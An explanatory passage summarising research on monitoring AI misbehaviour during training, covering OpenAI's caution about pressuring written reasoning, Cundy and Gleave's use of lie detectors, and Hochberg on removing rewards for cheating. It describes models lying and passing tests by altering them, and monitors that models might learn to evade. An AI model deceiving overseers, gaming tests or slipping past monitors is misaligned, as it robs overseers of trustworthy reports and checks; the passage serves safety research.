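Hochberg reports that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, even if performance suffers. OpenAI applies similar caution to its misalignment monitors: attempts flagged by the monitors still keep their rewards and stay in training. This protects the monitors' value as an independent check, but training can continue to reward misbehavior the company has already detected. OpenAI does use task graders in training to judge whether and how a model completed a task, and it is expanding them to reward models for stopping safely or correctly identifying a broken task.

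Cundy and Gleave make a qualified case for using detectors. A good detector directs expensive reviewers to the answers most likely to be lies, and some of their models became honest. They consider this safest when the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the model learns from a fixed set of answers, training keeps it close to an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training checks the result. They are unsure whether the approach would work for much larger models, which might learn from fewer undetected lies.

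Hochberg finds that removing the reward for cheating avoids the main weakness of penalizing it, which is that undetected cheating is still rewarded. For example, if a model passes tests by altering them, the developer can make the tests impossible to alter. The developer then uses alarms only to decide where to look, so a false alarm wastes an inspection but doesn't change the model. This works only for flaws that someone can find and fix, and a developer who relies on the monitor to find them won't fix the ones it misses.
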